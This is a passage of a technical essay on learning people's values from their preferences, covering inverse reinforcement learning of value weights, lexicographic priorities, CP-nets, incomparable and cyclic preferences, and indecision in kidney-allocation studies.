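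Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove these results. They also prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of p observable features, graded comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trips are enough to recover it. In practice nobody knows which trips those are, or whether the reward has that form, so the researchers used thousands.

Real experts are unlikely to produce grades like 0.57. The researchers suggest having people rate each trip on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and using the ratings in the formula in place of the alignments. This makes one step on the rating scale the unit. The weights then depend on whether a step from 3 to 4 is as large for sustainability as for efficiency, and the ratings can't show whether it is.

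Other methods need less detailed preferences. The follow-up by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, which also learns value systems for groups of people, uses only "better", "worse" or "equal" and defines a grounding as a set of weak orders, one for each value. The weights then apply to whatever numbers the network learns to represent those orders. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes further approaches, in which researchers either tell the rater which weights to apply or assume that the rater silently applies unknown weights before giving a single overall answer.

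### Learning the weights

Once the grounding is in place, the second step finds a person's weights from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method assumes that people usually take the action with the best long-run reward but sometimes take others, and that the chance of an action falls off exponentially as its expected reward drops. It works as follows:

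1. Start with arbitrary weights.
2. Compute how an agent with those weights would behave.
3. Count how often that agent would take each action in each situation, and compare the counts with the person's.
4. Raise the weight of any value that the person's behaviour serves better than the agent's does, and lower the weight of any value that it serves less well.
5. Repeat until the counts match.

Because the score is a weighted sum, each weight changes in proportion to the difference between the person's total for that value and the agent's. Once the two totals match for every value, the weights stop changing, even if they differ from the person's own weights.

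### Firefighters and Shanghai drivers

The researchers tested both steps in two simulations, repeating each experiment ten times. In the first, an agent fights a fire in a high-rise building that can be in any of 1,200 states. The agent has two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many people as possible whatever the danger. Evacuating a building during an intense fire serves proximity well but may go against professionalism, because it risks the firefighter's life.

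For each value, the network learned from 10,000 graded pairs of 50-step trajectories. On 1,000 random pairs, the preferences derived from the learned grounding matched those derived from the true one in 98.7% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the weights. The second step recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002, and the complete learned value systems ranked more than 99% of the pairs correctly.

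The other simulation used three values and 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. Sustainability meant using less fuel, efficiency meant taking less time, and comfort was lower on faster roads. With 7,000 graded pairs for each value, the learned grounding agreed with the true one on every test pair. The second step produced a simulated driver who took the same routes as the original in every run, apart from ties, but often had different weights.

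One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method returned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The table shows the average alignment of trips for these two drivers and for another simulated driver, who weighted all three values equally.

| Driver's weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights: 0, 0.33, 0.67 | −6.798 | −8.991 | −4.819 |
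| Learned weights: 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.795 | −8.858 | −4.817 |
| A different driver: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −6.796 | −8.993 | −4.819 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the small differences between a driver and its learned copy to randomly drawn starting points and ties between routes. Judging by these averages, someone who doesn't care about sustainability drives almost the same way in this city as someone who cares about it as much as anything else.

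This happens because the values are correlated. Cars in the simulation use less fuel on faster roads, so a road that is good for efficiency tends to be good for sustainability too. If fuel use were exactly proportional to time, weight could move from one value to the other at a fixed rate without changing any choices. An observer would need trips on which fuel and time favor different roads, since recording more trips on the same roads wouldn't help.

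Wrong weights can lead to wrong predictions and explanations even when they produce the right routes. For example, a new tunnel might improve the efficiency score by 1, worsen the sustainability score by 4 and leave comfort unchanged. The original driver gains 0.67 and loses nothing, so the driver takes the tunnel. The learned weights give a gain of 0.447 and a loss of 0.592, so they predict that the driver will avoid it. Some of this error also appears in the tests. On random pairs of trips, including many that no sensible driver would take, the learned weights for this driver ranked 95.0% correctly, the lowest figure among the ten drivers. An assistant that reported these weights would also tell someone indifferent to the environment that they cared about it somewhat, which is odd for a method promoted as a way to explain people's choices. One could instead report every set of weights that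 fits the choices.

These were also close to ideal conditions. The researchers built the agents with weighted sums as their value systems, so the simulations can't show whether people's value systems work that way. A formula computed the grades from the true rewards without noise. In the second step, the researchers took the counts from the agents' decision rules, but a real observer would have to estimate them from a limited number of trips. In the Shanghai simulation, the network's inputs were the same quantities that defined the three values, which made the grounding easy to learn.

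The method also assumes a shared grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this reasonable in fields such as medicine, where people largely agree on what values like autonomy mean, but not in every multicultural society. If two drivers mean different things by comfort, a difference between their comfort weights doesn't show that one cares about it more. The researchers' main aim for future work is to find suitable real-world data. They had already tried a similar approach on the Swiss train choices, but each of those was a single decision rather than a sequence.

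### Values that come strictly first

A weighted sum always lets a large enough gain on one value make up for a loss on another. Some people don't reason this way. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) cites several studies in which people used lexicographic priorities. A driver with such priorities might always take the faster route and consider fuel only when the times are equal.

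Suppose an analyst gives that driver a weight of t for each minute saved and u for each litre of fuel saved. The weighted sum ranks a route that is one minute slower higher once it saves more than t/u litres, but the driver will refuse the slower route however much fuel it saves. A larger t only raises the fuel saving at which the prediction fails, so no pair of weights works if the savings have no upper limit.

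Over a limited range, the two can be impossible to tell apart. If all trips take a whole number of minutes and none saves more than 40 litres, then t = 41 and u = 1 reproduce every one of the driver's choices. An analyst who tested only such trips would have a perfect fit and might conclude that the driver values a minute at 41 litres. (If time differences can be as small as one likes, the weights fail even with the 40-litre limit.)

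AI developers worry about this difference when one of the values is safety. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) notes that if a rule enters the reward as a finite penalty, a large enough reward for breaking it will outweigh the penalty. *SPA* (2025) therefore puts a language model's harmlessness strictly before its helpfulness, although it can only approximate this order because fully optimising harmlessness before turning to helpfulness isn't feasible. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise doesn't accept a loss on a higher-priority goal in exchange for a gain on a lower one. For each of the model's answers, it identifies the most important goal on which the answer falls short and has a specialist model for that goal correct it. In both cases the developers chose the order of priorities themselves and didn't have to infer it.

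Strict priorities have an advantage for inference because they need no units. Only the order of the options on each value matters, and dividing every fuel score by four doesn't change that order. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, learn such rankings from plain pairwise answers by searching for the list of priorities that agrees with the most answers. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) covers a more flexible version in which the priorities form a tree, so a driver could put fuel second on a motorway but comfort second on a country road.

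Pure priorities are often too strict. Few people would burn an extra tank of fuel to arrive one second earlier. Hüyük and colleagues allow for this with a threshold on each criterion. For criterion i, the chance that option x counts as significantly better than option y is

P(x better than y on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ[rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ]))

where rᵢ is the score on that criterion, εᵢ is the threshold and αᵢ sets how consistent the answers are. If neither option is significantly better on the first criterion, the decision passes to the second. With one criterion and a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Thresholds bring units back in, though, and they can also make preferences run in a circle.

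The researchers fitted this model to liver transplants in the United States. They used records of 4,070 patients on the 2019 waiting list and 3,942 organs, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received an organ and others who could have received it. Each patient had an estimated benefit (the extra days of life from the transplant) and an estimated need (based on how long the patient would survive without one).

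In an ordinary weighted sum, benefit had a weight of 0.0086 and need a weight of 0.0137, so a 160-day lead in benefit always outweighs a 100-day lead in need. In the lexicographic model, the first criterion depended almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. When patients differed by less than about 60 days in need, the trade-off between need and benefit was nearly constant, much as in a weighted sum. Above 65 days, practically no benefit could outweigh the difference in need.

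Hüyük and colleagues find the second account more plausible because it matches how the system works. The system offers organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians then accept or decline them partly according to benefit. This is a fair argument, but it relies on already knowing the procedure. It also concerns the priorities of an allocation system involving many people, which may differ from those of any one doctor.

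Predictive accuracy alone might not have shown which structure was right. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the same researchers generated 1,000 comparisons from a rule that prioritised keeping a patient's white blood cell count high enough over shrinking the tumour. On new comparisons, the lexicographic model was right 92.4% of the time. A model with a single learned reward, whose structure was wrong by construction, was still right 89.1% of the time.

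### Balance and context

A weighted sum can also fail on a short list of ordinary options. *Alignment by Socialization* mentions that fixed weights can't represent every efficient trade-off, meaning every option that no other option on the list beats on all criteria. Suppose three routes score 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10 on efficiency and sustainability. A driver who dislikes extremes might well choose the middle one, but no weights make it win. If the two weights add up to 1, the middle route always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

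The failure depends on how the grounding measures each value. If every score were replaced by its square root, the routes would still rank the same on each value, but the middle route would score 2 and 2, the others would score about 3.2 and 0, and equal weights would pick the middle route. So when a weighted sum fits badly, the person may not be weighing values, or may be weighing them on a scale that is not linear in the measured scores.

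Rescaling doesn't help when the direction of a preference depends on something else. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup. No sum of one number for the soup and one for the wine can represent these preferences, because white would need a higher number than red to match the choice with fish soup and a lower number to match the choice with vegetable soup.

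A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, records such preferences without any numbers. For each feature, the person first names the other features that affect what they want (for the wine, this is the soup). They then rank the possible choices for each case, on the understanding that everything else stays equal. In the example, three steps are enough to rank all the dinners:

- With fish soup, white wine beats red.
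- With red wine, fish soup beats vegetable soup.
- With vegetable soup, red wine beats white.

The order is therefore fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. The diner never said that soup matters more than wine, but the ranking implies it, since getting only the wine wrong is better than getting only the soup wrong. Boutilier and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. It is also a risk for anyone using the method, because people answering the questions about wine may not realise they are also setting priorities.

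A defender of weighted sums can reply that the list of values was incomplete. If we add a third value, whether the wine goes with the soup, a weighted sum works again. With 2 points for fish soup and 1 for a good match, the four dinners score 3, 2, 1 and 0. Any ranking of a finite list of options can be fitted by adding values like this. But the researcher has to know which value is missing, and the list explains less each time it is extended to fit an answer it didn't predict.

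Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a compromise in which the weights depend on context, so a driver might usually put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. They prefer this to replacing the sum with a second neural network, which could fit almost any pattern but would make the result much harder to interpret.

CP-nets have drawbacks too. Finding the best option is quick, because one can settle the features in order, starting with those that depend on nothing else. Deciding whether one given option beats another is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this is NP-hard even when the dependencies contain no loops, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The stated preferences may also leave the two options unranked. If a driver prefers less time and less fuel, each with all else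 equal, and neither preference depends on the other, a CP-net puts a route that is better on both at the top and one that is worse on both at the bottom, but it doesn't rank a fast route that uses more fuel against a slower one that uses less.

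## The view that some options cannot be ranked

Some philosophers and economists hold that people's own values leave certain pairs of options unranked, so any ranking of those pairs is an artifact of the method that produced it. For example, a CP-net might leave a fast route that uses more fuel and a slow route that uses less unranked. Asking the driver more questions may not help, because the driver may have no ranking to report.

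*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) rebuilds von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of lotteries without assuming that people can compare every pair of options. Aumann noted that several of the theory's conditions describe people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. A question may concern a situation the person will never face, or be too complicated to judge honestly. Someone may also prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the chances are reversed, and be unwilling to name the odds at which the two are equally good. The interviewer who placed Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff needed the person to name such odds.

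Others attribute the gaps in ranking to conflict between considerations. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that when the considerations behind a choice remain in conflict, each way of ranking the options is still admissible. The economist Amartya Sen raised the possibility that A is better than B and B is also better than A. Chang thinks both ideas reduce to the more common one, that neither option is better and they are not equally good.

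Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" both for gaps in a ranking and for strict priorities, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. The two are different, because a driver with strict priorities can still rank every route. James Griffin used the word for strict priorities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

### The small-improvement argument

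The main argument for gaps comes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later took it up. In Chang's version, someone compares a particular career as a corporate lawyer with a particular career as a philosopher, and the details make it as plausible as possible that neither is better. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
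2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The improved legal career would then beat the philosophical one, which contradicts step 3.
5. The original careers are therefore not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incomparable.

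A person with a complete hidden ranking could give the same answers if they noticed only large enough differences. Suppose the legal career scores 0, the philosophical one 0.8 and the improved legal one 1.5, and the person reports a preference only when two scores differ by more than 1. They will report preferring the improved legal career to the original, but no preference between the philosophical career and either legal one.

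Improving both careers tests this explanation. Suppose the person prefers each improved career to its plain version, but doesn't prefer improved law to plain philosophy or improved philosophy to plain law. No single scale with a fixed threshold fits these answers. Each improvement exceeds the threshold, so together they exceed twice the threshold. Improved law's lead over plain philosophy and improved philosophy's lead over plain law add up to the same total, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the person should have reported that preference.

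### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps one career is better but the person can't tell which. Chang calls this objection simple but powerful. Very different options are hard to compare, so people may mistake "I don't know which is better" for "neither is better". Someone whose estimate of the legal career could be off by the equivalent of $50,000 has no reason to change their answer over another $1,000.

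Chang replies with a case in which ignorance is unlikely to explain the failure to rank the options. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. The person knows everything relevant and has special authority about their own taste. Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades before one tastes the tea, and Chang suggested comparing two dresses that are both in view.

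This reply is convincing for tastes, but nobody has the same authority about which career is better or which policy is fairer. Chang's example for such cases is a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' writings at length, taken advice from around the world and concluded that neither shows more talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for its conclusion and has not merely failed to find a difference. A sceptic can answer that a careful committee would reach the same conclusion if there were a small difference.

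Another version of the argument doesn't rely on judgements about particular careers. It starts with a legal salary so low that the philosophical career is clearly better, and adds a dollar at a time until the legal career is clearly better. If a single dollar can't turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary in between at which neither is better. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar could turn the worse career into the better one, contrary to the assumption.

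But similar reasoning would also prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since one hair never makes the difference. Chang denies that her argument depends on this kind of vagueness, but Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that it can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than" and "equally good". John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes this with a formal model that allows both.

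For inferring values, the objection from ignorance matters more than the one from vagueness. If the person is merely unsure, a ranking exists and facts or advice may help them find it, but more information may not help if the comparison is vague or the options are incomparable. Questionnaire answers can look the same in either case.

### Several utility functions at once

A ranking with gaps needs a different representation from the one built by counting routes. Aumann showed that a single utility function can still fit such a ranking in a weaker sense, by always giving better options higher numbers. But it also gives numbers to unranked options, so someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell which comparisons the person had made.

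In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok used a whole set of functions to solve this problem for lotteries. They kept transitivity, continuity and independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions doesn't change their order. They dropped completeness. For a finite set of prizes, a preference relation meets these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

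p is at least as good as q ⟺ Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U

Here p(x) and q(x) are the chances of prize x in the two lotteries, so each sum is a lottery's average utility. One lottery is better than another when its average utility is at least as high under every function and higher under at least one. If each lottery has the higher average under some function, the two are incomparable.

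The same applies to certain outcomes. Suppose the driver's two routes have their original scores for efficiency and sustainability, and the driver has never settled whether efficiency matters twice or four times as much as sustainability. U then contains one function for each weighting.

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weights 2 and 1 | Weights 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City road | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
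| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −9.6 |
| Highway, slightly faster | −2.05 | −1.2 | −5.3 | −9.4 |
| Highway, much faster | −1.9 | −1.2 | −5.0 | −8.8 |

The two functions rank the city road and the ordinary highway differently, so those two options are incomparable. Both functions rank the slightly faster highway above the ordinary one, but they still rank it differently relative to the city road, as in the small-improvement argument. Both rank the much faster highway above the city road. Including the functions with weights between 2 and 4 would change none of these results, because any ranking that holds at both 2 and 4 also holds at every weight in between.

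An analyst who hasn't learned a driver's weights can use the same two functions. In this case, researchers call the preferences on which both functions agree "necessary preferences". The mathematics is the same whether the driver is undecided or the analyst doesn't know the weights.

### Telling indecision from indifference by choices

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue that choices can reveal an incomplete ranking, contrary to the usual conclusion of economists who identify preference with choice. Their approach uses choices from several menus and relaxes a standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if a person is willing to take A from a menu that includes B, they must also be willing to take A whenever both are available and they are willing to take B.

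The undecided driver breaks this rule. The driver is willing to take either the city road or the ordinary highway when those are the only options. When the slightly faster highway is added, the driver is still willing to take the city road but no longer the ordinary highway. An indifferent driver would reject the city road too, because equally good options compare in the same way with every third option.

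Eliaz and Ok's weaker condition allows this behaviour. It requires the driver to be willing to take route A from a menu if each route the driver does take from that menu appears in some menu from which the driver would take A. The driver would never take the ordinary highway when the faster one is available, so the requirement does not apply and the driver may leave the ordinary highway out.

The method works when an observer knows everything a person is willing to choose. But real choices are noisy, and the noise view explains the same pattern differently. Suppose the driver takes the slightly faster highway over the ordinary one 95% of the time, and splits evenly between the ordinary highway and the city road. Under Bradley–Terry, the faster highway should also beat the city road 95% of the time. If the actual figure is 52%, Bradley–Terry is wrong, but as with the coast road, a poor fit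 doesn't rule out a complete ranking. Choices alone would then not settle whether the driver has a complete ranking, which is a reason to let people report indecision directly.

### People who would rather flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 people had to pick a patient, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin.

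The group that was forced to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could also flip a coin, 30% of the answers were coin flips, and 89% of the remaining votes went to the more popular patient. The forced group's figure should have been about 77% if undecided people chose at random when forced, or 89% if they chose like everyone else, so the results rule out both explanations. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. This suggests that many of them leaned one way but still preferred not to decide.

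People may flip a coin between two options even when their values don't conflict. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was allowed. Nothing counts in favour of the heavier drinker, so a clash of values can't explain the coin flips. More likely, people thought that one extra drink a week was no reason to deny anyone a kidney, and used it as a tie-breaker only when forced to choose.

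The researchers wrote five models to compare possible causes of indecision. Each model gives separate scores to choosing patient i, choosing patient j and staying undecided. The probability of a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. In the table, u is a patient's utility, uₙ is the part of it that comes from feature n, and λ is a threshold fitted to each person. Swapping i and j in the score for choosing i gives the score for choosing j.

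| The person is undecided when | Score for choosing i | Score for staying undecided |
|---|---|---|
| the patients are too close | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| the patients are too far apart | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × \|u(i) − u(j)\| − λ |
| both have low utility | u(i) | λ |
| both have high utility | u(i) | 2 × the lower of u(i) and u(j) − λ |
| neither is better on every feature | the smallest of uₙ(i) − uₙ(j) | λ |

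For example, if patient i's utility is 1 higher than patient j's and λ is 1, the "too close" model predicts that the person will choose i 47% of the time, flip a coin 47% of the time and choose j 6% of the time.

A larger survey collected 40 answers from each participant. The researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the "too close" model performed best for 29, the "both high" model for 22, and the "too far apart" model, included only for completeness, for 11. A neural network performed best for 30 people but predicted so badly for others that its median result was worse than random guessing.

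The last model in the table, which comes closest to incomparability, was not the best fit for any participant. This is evidence against the view that conflicting values cause indecision, but the model is an extreme version of that view, in which one slightly worse feature is enough to count against an otherwise much better patient. Twenty answers per person are also few for distinguishing between five explanations. The other four models give each person a complete utility function, so they explain why someone who has a ranking might decline to state it.

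### Several rankings in one person

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model conflict more as a matter of degree. They suppose that a person judges a decision by several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting family. Each priority is a complete ranking with its own utility function and weight, as in a weighted sum, but the model keeps the evidence for each option separate instead of adding it all into one score.

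Let Δⱼ be how much better option A is than option B by priority j, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let ωⱼ be the weight of that priority. The evidence for each option is

for A: s⁺ = Σ ωⱼ × max(Δⱼ, 0)

for B: s⁻ = Σ ωⱼ × max(−Δⱼ, 0)

The total, r = s⁺ + s⁻, measures how much is at stake, and the difference, κ = s⁺ − s⁻, measures how far the evidence favours A. Two thresholds, τᵣ and τₖ, then determine the person's state:

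- If r is below τᵣ, the person is indifferent.
- If r reaches τᵣ but the size of κ is less than τₖ × r, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise the person prefers the option with more evidence.

Flanigan and Si take their examples from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit whatever the decision-maker doesn't spare. Suppose saving lives and protecting family each have a weight of 0.5, and both thresholds are 0.25. If a person must choose between sparing a thousand strangers and sparing their own mother, each priority fully supports a different side. Both sides have evidence of 0.5, so r is 1, κ is 0 and the person is in conflict. If the choice is between a plastic bag and an old sandwich, neither side has any evidence, and the person is indifferent. A weighted sum gives a difference of zero in both cases.

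The two states also respond differently to changes. If the support for the mother fell by a tenth, r would be 0.95 and κ 0.05, still well inside the conflict zone. A modest reason in favour of the bag wouldn't settle that choice either, because r would stay below its threshold, but a strong reason on one side would settle it at once. In the mother's case, the same strong reason would have to overcome everything on the other side. ("Indifference" here means that little is at stake, which is looser than saying that two options are exactly equally good.)

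When both thresholds are zero, the person always has a preference. If each priority can also be used to judge every case separately, the model becomes the family of score-based models that includes Bradley–Terry. The standard model is therefore a special case in which conflict can't arise, and evidence that people are rarely in conflict would be a good reason to use it.

The available evidence weakly supports the view that some options cannot be ranked. Flanigan and Si searched 20 transcripts from an earlier interview study about kidney allocation for signs of indecision. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one sign, and 8 did so on at least two of their three questions. One participant, asked to choose between a patient with a dependent who would live ten more years and a patient without one who would live twenty more, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But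 the signs included hedging and self-correction, which people also show when they are merely unsure.

### What a forced choice erases

A forced answer doesn't show whether someone had a clear preference, faced a hard conflict or was indifferent. How much harm this does depends on how people choose when undecided. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even when undecided, while the learner assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. When undecided, some simulated people chose at random, some followed their most important priority, and some chose the candidate most like themselves.

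The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. For people who fell back on their top priority, the learner gave that priority 0.13 too much weight on average, out of a total of 1. On randomly drawn cases, the learned rule lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility, but in the worst case it lost 17% to 39%. Forced choices may therefore be good enough for routine decisions and still give a misleading account of what the person values.

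Letting people report indecision avoided these distortions and made learning faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had a weight error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale that runs up to 2. A learner that discarded them, as Christiano and colleagues did with "unable to compare", had an error of 0.34. Even when the simulated people always chose according to Bradley–Terry, with no distortion, the error was 0.16. A report of conflict limits the weights from both directions because it shows that the two sides are close, while a plain choice shows only which side has more evidence.

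In simulations, asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, and the learner chose its questions to be informative. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to save effort.

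Comparing single cases can also fail to reveal a priority, because some priorities concern the pattern of decisions. Suppose a rule assigns two identical goods, each to Ann or Bob. An egalitarian would give one to each, so who should get the first depends on who gets the second. If an interviewer asks only about the first good, the egalitarian priority supports both answers equally, and the answer does not reveal it.

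Suppose the person gives this priority a weight of 0.9 and helping their relative Ann a weight of 0.1. They will lean towards Ann on both questions, so a learner that treats them separately will infer that Ann should get everything. But under the person's weights, sharing the goods scores 0.95 and giving both to Ann scores 0.10. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of forced comparisons of this kind can recover the missing weight. They propose first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weights.

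### Acting on a ranking with gaps

In the online discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, one participant argues that a real system offered a choice will do something, so a gap in its preferences is probably a failure of the model. An AI system that has learned a partial ranking faces the same problem, because it may have to choose between options that the ranking doesn't compare.

A partial ranking can leave most pairs of options unranked. If a developer allows every possible set of weights, one option ranks above another only when it is at least as good on every value. For two random options whose scores on each value are independent, the chance that either ranks above the other is one in two with two values, one in 16 with five and one in 512 with ten. A partial ranking is therefore useful only if the person has ruled out many of the possible weights.

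Defenders reply that an agent can choose any option that no other option beats, even if none is best. Sen illustrated this with the old story of the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Either haystack is better than starving, so the donkey should eat one of them. Similarly, a system choosing among the first three routes in the table may take either the city road or the slightly faster highway, but should never take the ordinary highway.

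This rule can go wrong over several steps. A system might swap the slightly faster highway for the city road, and later the city road for the ordinary highway. Neither swap is for a worse route, but the system ends up with a worse route than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Critics respond that the system then behaves as if it had one of the utility functions all along, here the one with weights of 4 and 1, so the gap makes no practical difference. That may be true of a single sequence of choices, but on another day the same system could keep the faster highway, which fits weights of 2 and 1. An observer who inferred a ranking from either day would be treating an arbitrary choice as evidence of what the system values.

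A default gives more definite instructions. The system keeps the current option unless every utility function favours a change, so a driver stays on whichever road they are already on, the highway or the city road. The drawback is that whoever sets the default decides every unranked case.

Chang argues that the options in many hard cases are comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. One can get from Talentlessi to Michelangelo by small steps, each changing one aspect of creativity, and Chang finds it implausible that any such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If no step can, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. The argument resembles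 the one that losing a single hair never makes a person bald, so it is open to the same dispute about vagueness. Chang believes that people can justify a choice only between comparable options, so parity would allow them to justify choices in these hard cases. She leaves the question of how to choose between options on a par for later work, so a system can't yet use parity to decide which one to take.

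The system can also hand the choice back to the person. For an assistant planning a trip, this takes a few seconds. Doing so is harder when many people share a decision, as in an example from McElfresh and colleagues. Sixteen people must choose X or Y, and X wins by 10 to 6. If they may also answer that they are undecided, 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 are undecided. Splitting those 7 votes evenly makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5. Which result is right depends on why the seven were undecided, and the vote count doesn't show that.

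## The view that preferences can form cycles

A ranking with gaps is still transitive, but some researchers give up transitivity too. They hold that someone can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, with a reason for each preference. Raheja and Pochhi give the usual explanation, that different attributes decide different comparisons. A method that turns such preferences into a ranking would lose something the person meant.

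### A cycle from three values

Suppose a person cares about three values and, when comparing two options, picks the one that scores higher on more of them. Three options score as follows, with higher numbers better.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on values 1 and 3, Y beats Z on values 1 and 2, and Z beats X on values 2 and 3. Each option wins one comparison on two of the three values, and the three comparisons form a cycle.

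No utility function u fits these preferences, because it would need u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which would make u(X) larger than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward function can represent cyclic preferences. A weighted sum fails for the same reason. With equal weights, all three options tie at 6, and any other weights get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

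Counting wins has the advantage of needing no units because, like strict priorities, it uses only the order of the options on each value. Its drawback is that it ignores the size of the differences. In the example, X beats Y by one point on two values but loses by two points on the other. Ignoring this discards useful information if the points are comparable across values, but a defender of weighted sums can't make that objection if they aren't.

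A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this person's answers, with each pair asked equally often, gives every option the same score because each option wins half its comparisons. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who flipped a coin at each question would get the same scores on average, even though the first person's answers are perfectly predictable and the coin flipper's are random.

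Developers often treat cycles as mistakes. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model aligned with human judgements. Its labels agreed with people's judgements more often than labels from human annotators alone (93% against 81% on objective questions, 84% against 76% on subjective ones). But the pipeline made several changes at once, so these figures don't show that the cycles were errors, and no one can check this using only the cleaned data.

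*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation for a language model's apparent cycles, that they come from mixing several coherent rankings. For example, value 1 alone ranks the options X, Y, Z, value 2 ranks them Y, Z, X, and value 3 ranks them Z, X, Y. Someone who judged each question by one value picked at random would choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often.

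With enough repeated questions, an observer could tell some cycles apart from such a mixture. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle. If the mixture stays the same from question to question, the three percentages can therefore total at most 200%. The person who counts wins reaches 300%. (Researchers have argued since at least 1969 about whether real individuals choose in cycles.)

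### Modelling each pair directly

The most direct way to allow cycles is to train a network that reads both options and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out two drawbacks. The prediction can change with the order of the options, and comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 runs of the network.

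Their alternative, the General Preference Model, processes each response once. It starts from the log-odds of a choice:

s(A, B) = ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)]

Swapping the options reverses the sign, so s(B, A) = −s(A, B). Mathematicians call a table of numbers with this property skew-symmetric. Bradley–Terry sets s(A, B) to the difference between two scores. The General Preference Model gives each option a list of numbers instead. In the smallest version each option is a point on a plane, with A at (a₁, a₂) and B at (b₁, b₂), and

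s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

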